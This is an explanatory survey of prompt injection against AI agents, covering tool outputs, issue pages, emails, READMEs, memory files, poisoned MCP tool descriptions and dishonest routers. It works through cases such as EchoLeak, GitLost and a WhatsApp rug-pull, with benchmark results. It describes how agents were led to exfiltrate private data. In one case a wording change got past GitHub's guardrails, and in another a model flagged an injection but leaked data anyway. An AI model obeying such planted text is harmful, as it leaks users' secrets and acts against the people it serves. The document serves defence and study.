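# Prompt injection through tool outputs and reverse proxies

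## How text from outside reaches a model and becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, an AI system that takes in text and produces more text. The attacker puts instructions where the model will read them, and the software then does something that neither its user nor its developer wanted. When such software could only answer questions, the usual damage was a wrong or embarrassing answer. AI agents can do more harm because they are programs that call a language model in a loop and act on its output by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Agents also take in a lot of text written by strangers, often through machines that strangers run.

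### Once round the agent loop

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent running on their own computer to fix a failing test in a project. The agent has one tool for running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), another for fetching web pages, and a third for searching the project's bug reports. The search tool comes from an outside tool server, which the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The bug behind the failing test has a public issue page, a discussion thread where anyone with an account can post. The agent sends its model requests to a router, a third-party server that forwards them to one of several providers, the companies that run the models.

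*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) describes routers as a common way for coding agents to reach models and reports 1.25 million downloads of one popular router template, New API.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent first combines the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed at the start of the model's input), a description of every tool, notes on the working folder and the agent's permissions, and the programmer's request. It sends this text to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running the test suite. The model cannot run anything itself, so the agent runs the tests, appends the output to the earlier text as a tool result, and sends it all back to the model. After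 reading an error message in that output, the model might ask for the issue page, which the agent fetches and appends too. The model might then request an edit to a source file and another test run. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary message instead of a tool call. One request from the programmer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Codex resends the conversation each time, with the new material at the end. A sentence from the issue page therefore stays in the context window, the single sequence of text a model reads before it produces its next output. It remains there for every later round unless the agent condenses a long conversation to keep it under the maximum length. Every request that passes through the router also contains the job's history.

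### Labels without a border

Providers rarely show how their servers turn this bundle into the model's input. The guide *OpenAI Harmony Response Format* (OpenAI, 2025) shows this for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. Every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. Each message consists of a start marker, the name of the role, a second marker, the content and an end marker, and the next message follows directly. The model therefore receives the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the programmer's request, the earlier tool calls and the text of the issue page as one continuous sequence of tokens, the numbered word fragments that models process.

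The roles are ranked to settle conflicts between instructions, with system at the top and tool at the bottom. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, gives tool results and quoted text no authority by default. A model should ignore commands in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to that text. OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

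Only training enforces the separation between instructions and data inside a language model. An ordinary processor, by contrast, can mark a region of memory as data and will then not run code from it. *ASIDE* (2025) notes that current language models have no comparable separation built in, and proposes a way to add one. In a standard model, a given word enters the network as the same list of numbers whether it is part of an instruction or part of the data.

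In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how several models internally represent role labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the classifier gave passages in the style of the model's private reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The probability was 83% when the researchers removed all the labels. When they relabelled the whole conversation as user text, the classifier gave those passages an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text.

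These percentages come from one conversation in one small model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. They also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data. The attack succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier found the least confusion about roles and 70% where it found the most. So the labels do affect the model, but other cues about who is speaking can override them.

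### Direct and indirect injection

The software developer Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He wrote it on 12 September 2022, a day after the data scientist Riley Goodside posted some examples. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate text that told it to drop the translation and print something else, and GPT-3 did so. The firm Preamble had already reported the flaw to OpenAI privately in May 2022 under the name "command injection", according to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026).

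In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the application. Within days of Willison's post, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that answered any mention of remote work, and users competed to make it print nonsense and threats. The company running the bot was attacked by the bot's own users, who could see what they typed and how it replied.

Applications had begun to feed search results, web pages and emails to models when Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could plant instructions in that material for someone else's model to retrieve. They demonstrated this against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. In this attack, which they named indirect prompt injection, someone who is neither the user nor the developer places instructions in material the model reads as data. The attacker needs no account with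 the application and no contact with the victim. Their paper, *Not what you've signed up for*, argues that when an application retrieves text, processing an untrusted page comes close to running a stranger's program.

In the programmer's case, an indirect injection could be a comment on the issue page. The agent opens that page on the programmer's behalf and with the programmer's permissions, even though the programmer may never open it.

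### Why the comparison with SQL injection helps, and where it fails

The word "injection" comes from an older problem with SQL, the language programs use to give commands to databases. A carelessly written program that looks up customers might paste whatever the customer typed into the middle of a SQL command. If the typed text contains the right punctuation, the database treats the rest of it as a new command, and a stranger can read or delete the records. Willison saw the same fault in software built on GPT-3, where developers pasted their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string.

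The comparison is useful because it puts the fault in how the software assembles its input. An engineer who has dealt with SQL injection will immediately ask where the untrusted text comes from and what it gets mixed with. But SQL injection has a dependable cure, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the customer's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command. Willison hoped that model providers might offer something similar. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison admitted to not knowing how to stop the attack reliably, and in April 2023 updated the original post to say that the parameterised approach was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

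The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now warns engineers against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on its website in December 2025, David C argues that the analogy leads people to expect a cure. A database engine processes commands and stored values differently, so a fix can enforce a difference that already exists. A language model uses all of its input to predict the next token, so there is no such difference to enforce. Filters also work poorly because anyone can rephrase an English instruction endlessly, whereas SQL has a fixed grammar, so a list of forbidden phrases will always have gaps.

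A customer's name should have no influence on which command a database runs, but an agent fetches an issue page so that the page can influence what it does. If a maintainer writes in the thread that upgrading a certain library fixes the bug, a good agent upgrades the library. Blocking all outside text from affecting the agent's actions would also stop it from fixing the test. The system therefore has to separate suggestions that serve the programmer's request from suggestions that serve someone else.

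David C prefers a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. The coding agent fits this description well, since it can run commands on the programmer's machine and a stranger commenting on the issue page cannot. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and so recommends limiting what a confused one can do.

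Whether "inherently" is right remains open. Willison tied the difficulty to current architectures, which *ASIDE* attempts to change. So far, though, results have supported the pessimists. Earlier experiments cited in *ASIDE* found that none of the tested models reliably separated instructions from data. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), still described prompt injection as unresolved (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

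### Encryption, proxies and the router

Besides leaving text for an agent to find, an attacker can change text on its way to the agent. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser, protects one connection between two machines. The server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two machines agree on keys. After that, anyone along the path sees only scrambled data and cannot alter it unnoticed. TLS is largely meant to keep out a man-in-the-middle, someone who relays messages between two parties and reads or changes them in passing.

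TLS protects data only while it travels between the two ends of a connection. A reverse proxy is a server that accepts requests on behalf of another server and forwards them. Large websites routinely use such proxies, for instance to spread visitors over many machines. The programmer's router is also a reverse proxy. The agent opens a TLS connection to the router, which decrypts the request, chooses one of its accounts with a provider, attaches that account's credential and sends the request on over a second TLS connection. The reply comes back the same way. Even when both connections are secure, the whole exchange is readable inside the router, including the prompt, the tool results, any passwords they contain, and the tool calls in the reply.

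Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, therefore call the router a machine-in-the-middle by design. Certificates do not help, because the router's certificate is genuine and correctly identifies the router. The programmer chose the router, perhaps because it gives access to many providers with one address, one key and one bill. The agent cannot compare what it receives with what the model produced. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, found that no provider enforces a cryptographic check on messages between the client and the model. The programmer cannot tell an honest router from a dishonest one, and someone else can take control of an honest one.

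### Where an outsider can insert text

Outsiders can interfere with the programmer's job at four points. The issue page is the most open, since anyone with an account can write there and an attacker doesn't have to break into anything. The text reaches the model as a tool result, under the lowest-ranking label.

Whoever runs the tool server writes the results of each search, as well as the description of the search tool, which is written before any search takes place. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists hidden instructions in such descriptions as one way a malicious MCP server can extract data. The description enters the model's input with more authority than the issue page does. OpenAI's Harmony format puts the definitions of function tools in the developer message, which ranks above the user message, so a stranger's description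 of a search tool can outrank the programmer's request.

Text can also be changed in transit between the agent and the issue page, tool server or router, or between the router and the provider. TLS prevents outsiders from doing this if the software uses it and checks the certificates. Otherwise, someone who can intercept the traffic can rewrite it much as the machine at the far end could.

The router handles every exchange between the agent and the model. Its operator can add text to any part of a request, including the system prompt and the programmer's own messages, where the ranking of roles gives the added text high priority. The operator can also leave the request alone and replace the tool call in the model's reply with a different one, which the agent would run with the programmer's full permissions. Strictly speaking, this substitution is not prompt injection, because nobody has misled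 the model, and even a model that resisted every planted instruction could not prevent it.

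## Instructions hidden in web pages, emails and documents

A stranger can put instructions in a comment on the issue page, and these can mislead the coding agent even when no machine in the chain alters the page. Emails and a software project's setup notes can carry instructions in the same way.

An attack of this kind causes harm only if the attacker places the text, the agent retrieves it, the model treats it as a request, and the agent acts on that request with the user's permissions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and described a similar sequence with additional stages for persistence and recovery. They point out that text planted in one component may take effect much later in another.

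A failure at any of the first four stages stops the attack, so defenders can intervene at several points. Evidence on how well these interventions work is limited. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source matched a safeguard to an attack, but only 278 included a direct test.

### Placing the text

Placement costs very little. Email is as open as the issue page, since an attacker needs only an employee's address.

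The attacker can also hide the text from people, because a web page's code can include elements that never appear on screen. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers, which have an AI agent that can read pages and sometimes act on them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read hidden page elements, but the agents in Brave, Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Perplexity's Comet did not.

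Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text could also steer coding agents through Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency.

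An agent that receives only what a person would see on the page is safe from invisible text. Visible instructions can still go unnoticed, because the user often isn't looking at the page and an attacker can word the instructions like ordinary business prose.

### Getting it retrieved

Planted text does nothing until an agent reads it. An agent may open a web page because the user sent it there or because the page came up in a search. Workplace assistants usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document store and adds the best matches to the context window.

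In a common design, the software cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It will therefore pick an email about one narrow subject only when someone asks about that subject. An attacker can make this more likely by sending several emails, or one long email that covers many subjects.

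A company can block this stage by excluding outside material from the search unless the user asks for it. That makes the assistant less useful, because much of what people want from an inbox assistant concerns mail from outsiders.

### From request to harm

For the attack to work, the model must then treat the planted text as an instruction. Training and filters can make this less likely, but Ye and colleagues showed in experiments that role labels alone don't prevent it.

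The effect of a hidden instruction depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that an agent inside a browser shares the user's access to bank accounts, health portals and social media. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested browser agents on tasks that only required reading. Text on a page led the agent to a consent screen on a second site, where one click would grant access that the user had never mentioned and that can outlast the task.

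Narrower permissions help even after the model has been fooled. *The Agent Clicks Approve* cites an experiment that replayed the same model-issued action under broad credentials and under credentials limited to the task. Whether the action went through depended on the credentials.

To steal data, an attacker needs planted text, an agent with access to private information, and a way to send that information out. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and reports having seen it in a dozen products. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. An attacker doesn't need private data to make an agent buy something or delete a file, and may not even need an instruction to make it give a false answer. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a fake banking site whose phone number ends up in an agent's saved chat history. When the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, the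 agent gives the fake one.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved all of these stages. Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files and chat history. Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, found the flaw, and Ravia (2025) described the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

An outsider sent one email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about work, Copilot retrieved part of the email along with internal material. Following the email's instructions, the model picked out the most sensitive information in its context window and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically requested the image from that address, which sent the data to the attacker. The employee did not have to click anything or even open the email.

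The attack got past four protections:

- Microsoft had a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections. The email read like office instructions for its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
- Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed some of the ways of writing a link.
- A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites. One of those was a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the data left by way of Microsoft.
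- Copilot normally names the sources of an answer. The email told it to leave this one out.

The second and third failures are ordinary web security faults that engineers can find and fix one by one. The first is harder to fix because a sentence asking an employee to gather project files may be legitimate. Ravia considers the central fault to be a separate one, which Aim Labs calls an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation caused the model to use data from inside it without the user's consent.

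*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the timeline from public reports. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Public disclosure followed on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

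Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the overlooked kind of link, and embedded images, from incoming outside content. This closes one route for sending data out, but the model may still follow instructions in an email. They also list which defences should stop each step of the attack in a table. They expect strict rules on loading images to stop data from being sent out automatically, but don't expect marking outside text as untrusted to be enough on its own. These are judgements, as they ran no experiments.

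An earlier Copilot flaw worked in much the same way, except that the user had to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how an email made Copilot search the inbox and add what it found to the link, using characters that the screen did not display. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

ShadowLeak, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, went further than EchoLeak. It used hidden text in an email to direct ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could read the user's Gmail and browse the web. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers. A company monitoring its own computers and browsers might therefore not have detected the theft.

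### A public issue that opened a private repository

Attackers can target coding agents in a similar way. GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their projects, recently introduced Agentic Workflows, which start an AI agent when something happens in a project, such as someone opening an issue. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes an attack on this feature by the security company Noma.

The researchers set up a workflow that ran whenever someone was assigned an issue. The agent could read the issue, post a public comment and read the organisation's other repositories (project folders), including private ones. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, written as a plausible request from a sales executive. When the issue was assigned, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi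 tried variations until a small change in wording got past them.

An attacker would have needed no access to the organisation and no programming skill. The leak was possible only because the workflow let the agent both read private content and post comments. Each permission is easy to justify separately, and a team may not notice that together they allow a leak.

### A browser agent that carries data between sites

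Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to protect users from hostile pages. It prevents one site from reading or changing another site's content, even when both are open at once or one is embedded in the other. For example, a shop's page can display another company's advertisement, but the advertisement cannot read what the customer types into the shop's form.

An agent that reads the whole page can undo this separation. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that four of the agents they tested read content embedded from other sites: Atlas in its "Agent Mode", Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet. With Atlas, they showed that an outer page could steal content from a page embedded in it, and vice versa. In the attack they describe, the user asks for a summary, and the agent types that summary, including the other site's content, into a form that sends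 it to the attacker.

How much this proves about real attacks is disputed. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection. The researchers had tested whether an agent would act on a page's text by asking it to do what the page instructed, which is more help than a real attacker would get. Atlas complied, while Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini refused. Roesner and Kohlbrenner reply that they were studying what happens after an injection succeeds, and that researchers regularly report new injections for all of these agents. Their evidence is good on the narrower question of what follows a successful injection. It shows that several browsers now rely on a model's judgement for some of the protection that the same-origin policy used to provide.

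Firefox had the most cautious design. Its agent receives a page's text, without embedded content, only when the user presses a button to summarise the page. This prevents the agent from leaking anything else, but it also can't fill in forms. On the study's web page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise users to be careful with all such features, especially Claude for Chrome, which can run its own code inside web pages.

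### When following the document is the task

A programmer who asks an agent to set up a software project wants it to follow the README, the file that explains how to install the project. The agent therefore can't just ignore the README's instructions, as agents arguably should have done with the email and the issue in the earlier cases.

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one of the steps is malicious. They collected 500 README files from GitHub, split evenly across five programming languages, and added to each a plausible instruction that would send a private file to an outside server. An attacker could spread such an instruction by publishing a project or by getting a change to someone else's documentation past reviewers.

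The main tests used Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agent had a command line, access to files and a network connection. Kao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached the outside server they controlled. They averaged the results of three runs, each using 200 randomly chosen files.

The attack succeeded in up to 85% of attempts. The programming language and the position of the added line made little difference. In a smaller test, with seven attempts per condition, the agent uploaded the file six times when the instruction was in the README itself, all seven times when it was in a document one or two links away, and three times when it was five links away. When the instruction was to email the file, the agent did so only once or twice in seven attempts. Kao and colleagues suggest that it had learned to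 be wary of email but not of copying files.

The paper concludes that agents should follow no more than one level of links. Its figures give little support for this, since the upload never failed at a depth of one link. With only seven attempts per condition, the differences between nearby depths may also be due to chance.

Other models behaved similarly in a simulation. Kao and colleagues counted how often a model called a function that would have leaked data, and the rates for four models ranged from 46% to 79%. Among the other agents they tried, OpenDevin found the private file and issued the right command to send it, but its sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs) blocked the connection. Kao and colleagues consider this a limit on what the agent could do, not a sign of security, although the block did protect the file.

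People did not catch the added instructions either. Fifteen participants each read three README files and marked sentences that needed clarifying or removing, and none identified the malicious step. But they were not looking for attacks, and all came from one university, so the result applies more to casual reading than to a security review.

Some automatic detectors did better than the study's abstract suggests. The rule-based scanners were poor, and three of them flagged 70% to 90% of harmless files. But when the researchers asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whether each file was safe, the models flagged 90% of the files with an added instruction and none of the harmless ones. They missed most instructions placed behind a link, probably because the file they judged contained only the link. GPT-4o caught 30% of these and o3 caught 10%.

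The 85% figure comes from an older generation of models, so it should not be read as a current rate. The underlying difficulty remains, because a user who says "install this project by following its README" delegates authority to the document, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows. A rule against obeying documents would forbid this task, but a rule that told the model to obey them would also allow the malicious step.

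The agent therefore has to judge each step by what it does and whether the task calls for it. Whether uploading a file is legitimate or theft can depend on the project. *The Agent Clicks Approve* tests this by including a condition in which the user's task authorises the action. An agent that refused every approval would fail that condition.

Kao and colleagues recommend that agents trust a downloaded project's documentation less than they trust the user, and ask the user before sending local files over the network. But users may ignore these requests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people who see many warnings stop paying attention to them.

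Inspecting the project beforehand may not be enough either. Udinmwen (2026), in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, reported a demonstration against Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which the repository contained no malicious code. The harmful code was in a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address directory, and the agent ran it while trying to fix an error.

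### Instructions that stay

Closing a conversation normally clears the context window, including any planted text. But many agents now keep notes between sessions, so an instruction saved in those notes can reappear in a later session. Claude Code reads a project file named CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and Codex reads one named AGENTS.md. Users write these files to record their preferences and the project's rules, and the agent may update them.

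In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested both agents with four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted instructions in its files. One was aimed at stealing credentials, another at unauthorised use of a tool, and a third at favouring a brand. They then gave the agent ordinary tasks. Some trials ended after one session. Others continued with an unrelated task, during which the agent might rewrite its notes, and then another test.

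In an initial exploration, outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite its own memory files. This finding is encouraging but tentative, because the main experiments skipped that step and began with the files already compromised. In those experiments, planted instructions could affect both the current session and later ones, at rates that varied widely between models and goals.

An attacker may be able to reach those files without the agent's help. Programmers share them in public repositories, and anyone who copies one also copies every instruction in it. Malicious software can change them too. Gadgil and colleagues describe a Cisco demonstration in which a harmful software package altered Claude Code's stored memory, which affected every project on the machine. Anthropic has since blocked that method of attack.

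Other agents save past interactions in a searchable store, similar to the document stores behind workplace assistants. *InjecMEM* (2026) shows that a single interaction can leave an entry that steers later answers towards an output the attacker chose. The experiments mostly used synthetic data and harmless outputs. The result is compatible with the resistance that Gadgil and colleagues saw, because their agents had to decide to edit a trusted file.

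*MemHarmBench* (2026) measures three things separately: whether the agent encountered an instruction, whether it kept the instruction in memory, and whether it later acted on it. An agent can seem to have resisted an attack in the first session but still have stored the text. Deleting the original email or web page does not remove the stored copy. Users can read a project file and compare it with earlier versions, but memory that the agent's software manages is largely hidden from them.

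## Tool servers that supply false descriptions and results

In the examples so far, the tools have worked as described, and the hostile text came from whoever wrote the page, email or file they returned. But the programmer's bug-search tool comes from an outside server, and whoever runs that server can lie about both what the tool does and what it found.

### What a tool server adds to the model's input

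When an agent connects to an MCP server, it asks for a list of tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, the server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that lists the tool's inputs and can describe each one in words. The agent's software copies this material into the context window so that the model can choose a tool. The server also writes the result of every call to its tools.

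Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, point out that the model reads text from an MCP server's author at three stages: tool descriptions while it plans, input descriptions while it fills in a call, and results after the call. MCP sets no limit on the length or content of a description.

A server can therefore steer the model before it calls any of the server's tools, as Trail of Bits warned in *Jumping the line* (2025). Asking the user to approve each call does not prevent this, because the descriptions are already in the context window before the first call. The context window also holds descriptions from every connected server, so the bug-search tool's description could influence how the agent uses the shell, even though the search server has no access to it.

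### Forms of tool poisoning

On 1 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published *MCP Security Notification*, the first public notice of attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description. The company called these attacks "tool poisoning". The tool may do exactly what its name suggests, but its description also contains instructions to do something else, usually framed as a condition for using the tool properly. The model treats these instructions as part of the documentation.

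In a "rug pull", the server supplies a harmless description when the user approves the tool and a poisoned one later. The attacker doesn't need to change any software on the user's machine, since the agent fetches the tool list from the server. A server that passed an audit can also behave differently later. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) traces the problem to MCP's lack of version pinning, which would tie an approval to one exact text.

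Shadowing uses one tool's description to change how the model uses another. The model doesn't need to call the attacker's tool, because the harmful call goes to a trusted server and runs with that server's permissions.

A malicious server can also return a false result when the agent calls a tool. The result might imitate a message from the user and announce a more urgent task, or it might be a fake error message with instructions to do something else before trying again. Fake errors are plausible because legitimate tools return similar messages. The specification advises agents to pass a tool's errors to the model so that it can correct its request. Text from a web page also reaches the model through tool results, but a server's owner can see each request before replying and tailor the false result to it.

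### The WhatsApp demonstration

A week after its first notice, Invariant Labs combined a rug pull with shadowing. Its *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and to an attacker's server whose only tool returned a fact of the day.

The fact tool had an innocent description when the user approved it. From the second launch, the server supplied a new description containing instructions to send WhatsApp messages to a different number and include the user's chat history, with a technical-sounding reason for doing so. When the user asked the agent to send a message, the history went to the attacker, even though the agent never called the fact tool. Isolating the attacker's server would not have helped, because the data left through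 the trusted server. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because the attacker was the recipient.

The user had two opportunities to stop this. The first came when they approved the fact tool, but the server later replaced the description they had approved, and the agent software did not announce the change. The second was a dialog for confirming the outgoing message. It showed a phone number, which someone who picks contacts by name might not check, and what looked like a short greeting. The rest of the message was visible only by scrolling sideways. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that the approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline, another coding agent, also require sideways scrolling.

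The researchers showed that the attack can work, but reported no success rate. They also leaked the user's contacts using only an incoming WhatsApp message, though that took more effort. They suspected that models give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions.

Microsoft (2026) reports that attackers have since used similar techniques against companies' agents. It names no victims, but describes a typical case in which a finance team approves an outside service for checking suppliers' bank details. A developer then changes the tool's description but not its name or visible summary. The next time an analyst asks about a supplier, the agent attaches a summary of thirty unpaid invoices to its request. The agent was allowed to read the invoices and to contact the service, so an alarm that looks for forbidden actions might not go off.

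### MCP Security Bench

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models against malicious servers. They made 405 malicious tools by altering copies of 304 working tools from an MCP platform, and combined these with 65 ordinary tasks and six attacker goals to produce 2,000 test cases. The tools actually ran, and the researchers checked the workspace afterwards to see, for example, whether the agent had changed a file.

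The attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average, but some successes were minor. The highest rate, 76.5%, was for tools that requested an unnecessary input. In the paper's example, that input is the name of the language model, and exposing it does far less harm than exposing a private file.

The rates for particular models say more about how the attacks work. Zhang and colleagues found large differences between instructions in descriptions and instructions in results:

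| Model | Instruction in description | Result posing as user | False error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 91.8% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 65.6% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of these models, usually obeyed a tool result that posed as the user and almost never obeyed a poisoned description. GPT-5 did the reverse. A possible explanation is that developers trained newer models to distrust tool results while still trusting the part of the input that holds tool descriptions. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits Invariant Labs' suspicion. It also suggests that training models to ignore instructions in web pages may do little to protect them from a dishonest tool server.

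They also tried a detector that looks for risky tool use. It reduced the average attack success rate to 28.69%, but the share of user tasks that the agents completed fell from 56.5% to 48.91%.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable, since carrying out an attack also takes skill with tools. Tests of newer models don't support this as a general rule. In November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli published tests of 18 models in 45 attack scenarios. The success rate was 22.9% overall, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. In most successful attacks, the only recorded effect was that the agent called the attacker's tool. A secret reached the attacker's server in 12.1% of successful attacks, or about 3% of all tests.

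The same study tested each model with 11 agent frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents, and also without one. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of these setups, and a review of the code found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any framework. Two frameworks did better by accident. Pydantic AI, for instance, blocked some attacks because it rejects duplicate tool names. Nearly all the resistance therefore came from the model, so a developer who switches to a cheaper model may lose it without changing anything else. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified a description as a prompt injection but sent the data anyway. The scenarios were fixed in advance, so a low attack success rate in this study may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

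### Tools that offer to help other tools

A malicious description can work without an instruction that looks out of place. *Les Dissonances*, which Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026, studied tools that agents call because they offer a plausible service to another tool. One popular tool finds financial news but needs a company's stock symbol. The researchers added a tool that offered to convert company names into symbols, and the agent called it first, even though the model already knew the symbols.

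Once the extra tool is part of the job, its author can use it for "harvesting" or "polluting". Harvesting means collecting information the tool does not need by listing it as an input, which the agent fills in from the user's request or from other tools' results. Polluting means returning false data. A tool that runs before the trusted one can corrupt its input, and a tool that runs afterwards can alter its output on the pretext of checking it. In one test run, the agent looked up Nike when the user had asked about Netflix.

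Li and colleagues automated the attack with a program called Chord. They collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used agent frameworks, and ran the 66 that didn't require paid accounts or complicated environments. For each of these, Chord wrote a matching malicious tool and tested it on five tasks using GPT-4o. It inserted the malicious tool next to 75% of the 66 targets, harvested data in attacks on 72% and polluted the results of 68%.

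These figures are the shares of tools for which the attack worked at least once in five attempts, so they are not comparable with the success rates in MCP Security Bench. Chord's malicious tool was already available to the agent, so the results do not show how often developers would install such a tool. The tools did not use MCP, but Li and colleagues argue that the attack also applies to MCP agents because they too choose tools by their descriptions.

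Existing defences had little effect. In a smaller test on ten of the targets, the malicious tool was called before the trusted one in 78% of attempts with no defence and in 60% to 77% with one of four defences in place. The defences did not reduce harvesting by such tools. They mostly look for text unrelated to the task, but an offer to look up a stock symbol is related to it. Weaker models were harder to attack, apparently because they often failed to identify how the two tools were related. Li and colleagues did not test the newest models.

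### What MCP has changed

The November 2025 version of the specification already told developers to treat descriptions as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* points out that this version also stated that the protocol could not enforce its own security principles.

A new version of the Model Context Protocol followed on 28 July 2026. Servers should now identify themselves in every result, and they must not offer different tools on different connections, although the list can still vary with the user's credentials and change over time. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists stricter checks on the services that issue login credentials, which make it harder to misuse a credential meant for another service. A dishonest server can pass these checks and ignore the rule about connections. It also chooses the name it reports, and according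 to the specification that name may not be unique.

None of the listed changes requires servers to sign their descriptions or agents to remember the version that a user approved. There are proposals for both. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) describes one that would make servers publish a digest of every tool, a short code computed from the tool's definition that changes whenever the definition does. That proposal was still not in the specification on 1 May. Sharif (2026) proposed signed messages and integrity checks on tool definitions in *MCPS*, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards.

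Users can already add pinning themselves with the scanner mcp-scan, which records each tool description the first time it runs and warns of later changes, according to MCP Playground's *MCP Security in 2026*. A project listed on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, tested 20 pinning policies on eight kinds of changes to tool definitions. Recording only what the approval dialog displayed caught one kind, while recording the full definition caught seven. However, in 120 calls to two models, most of the changes that a description-only pin missed had no effect on either model.

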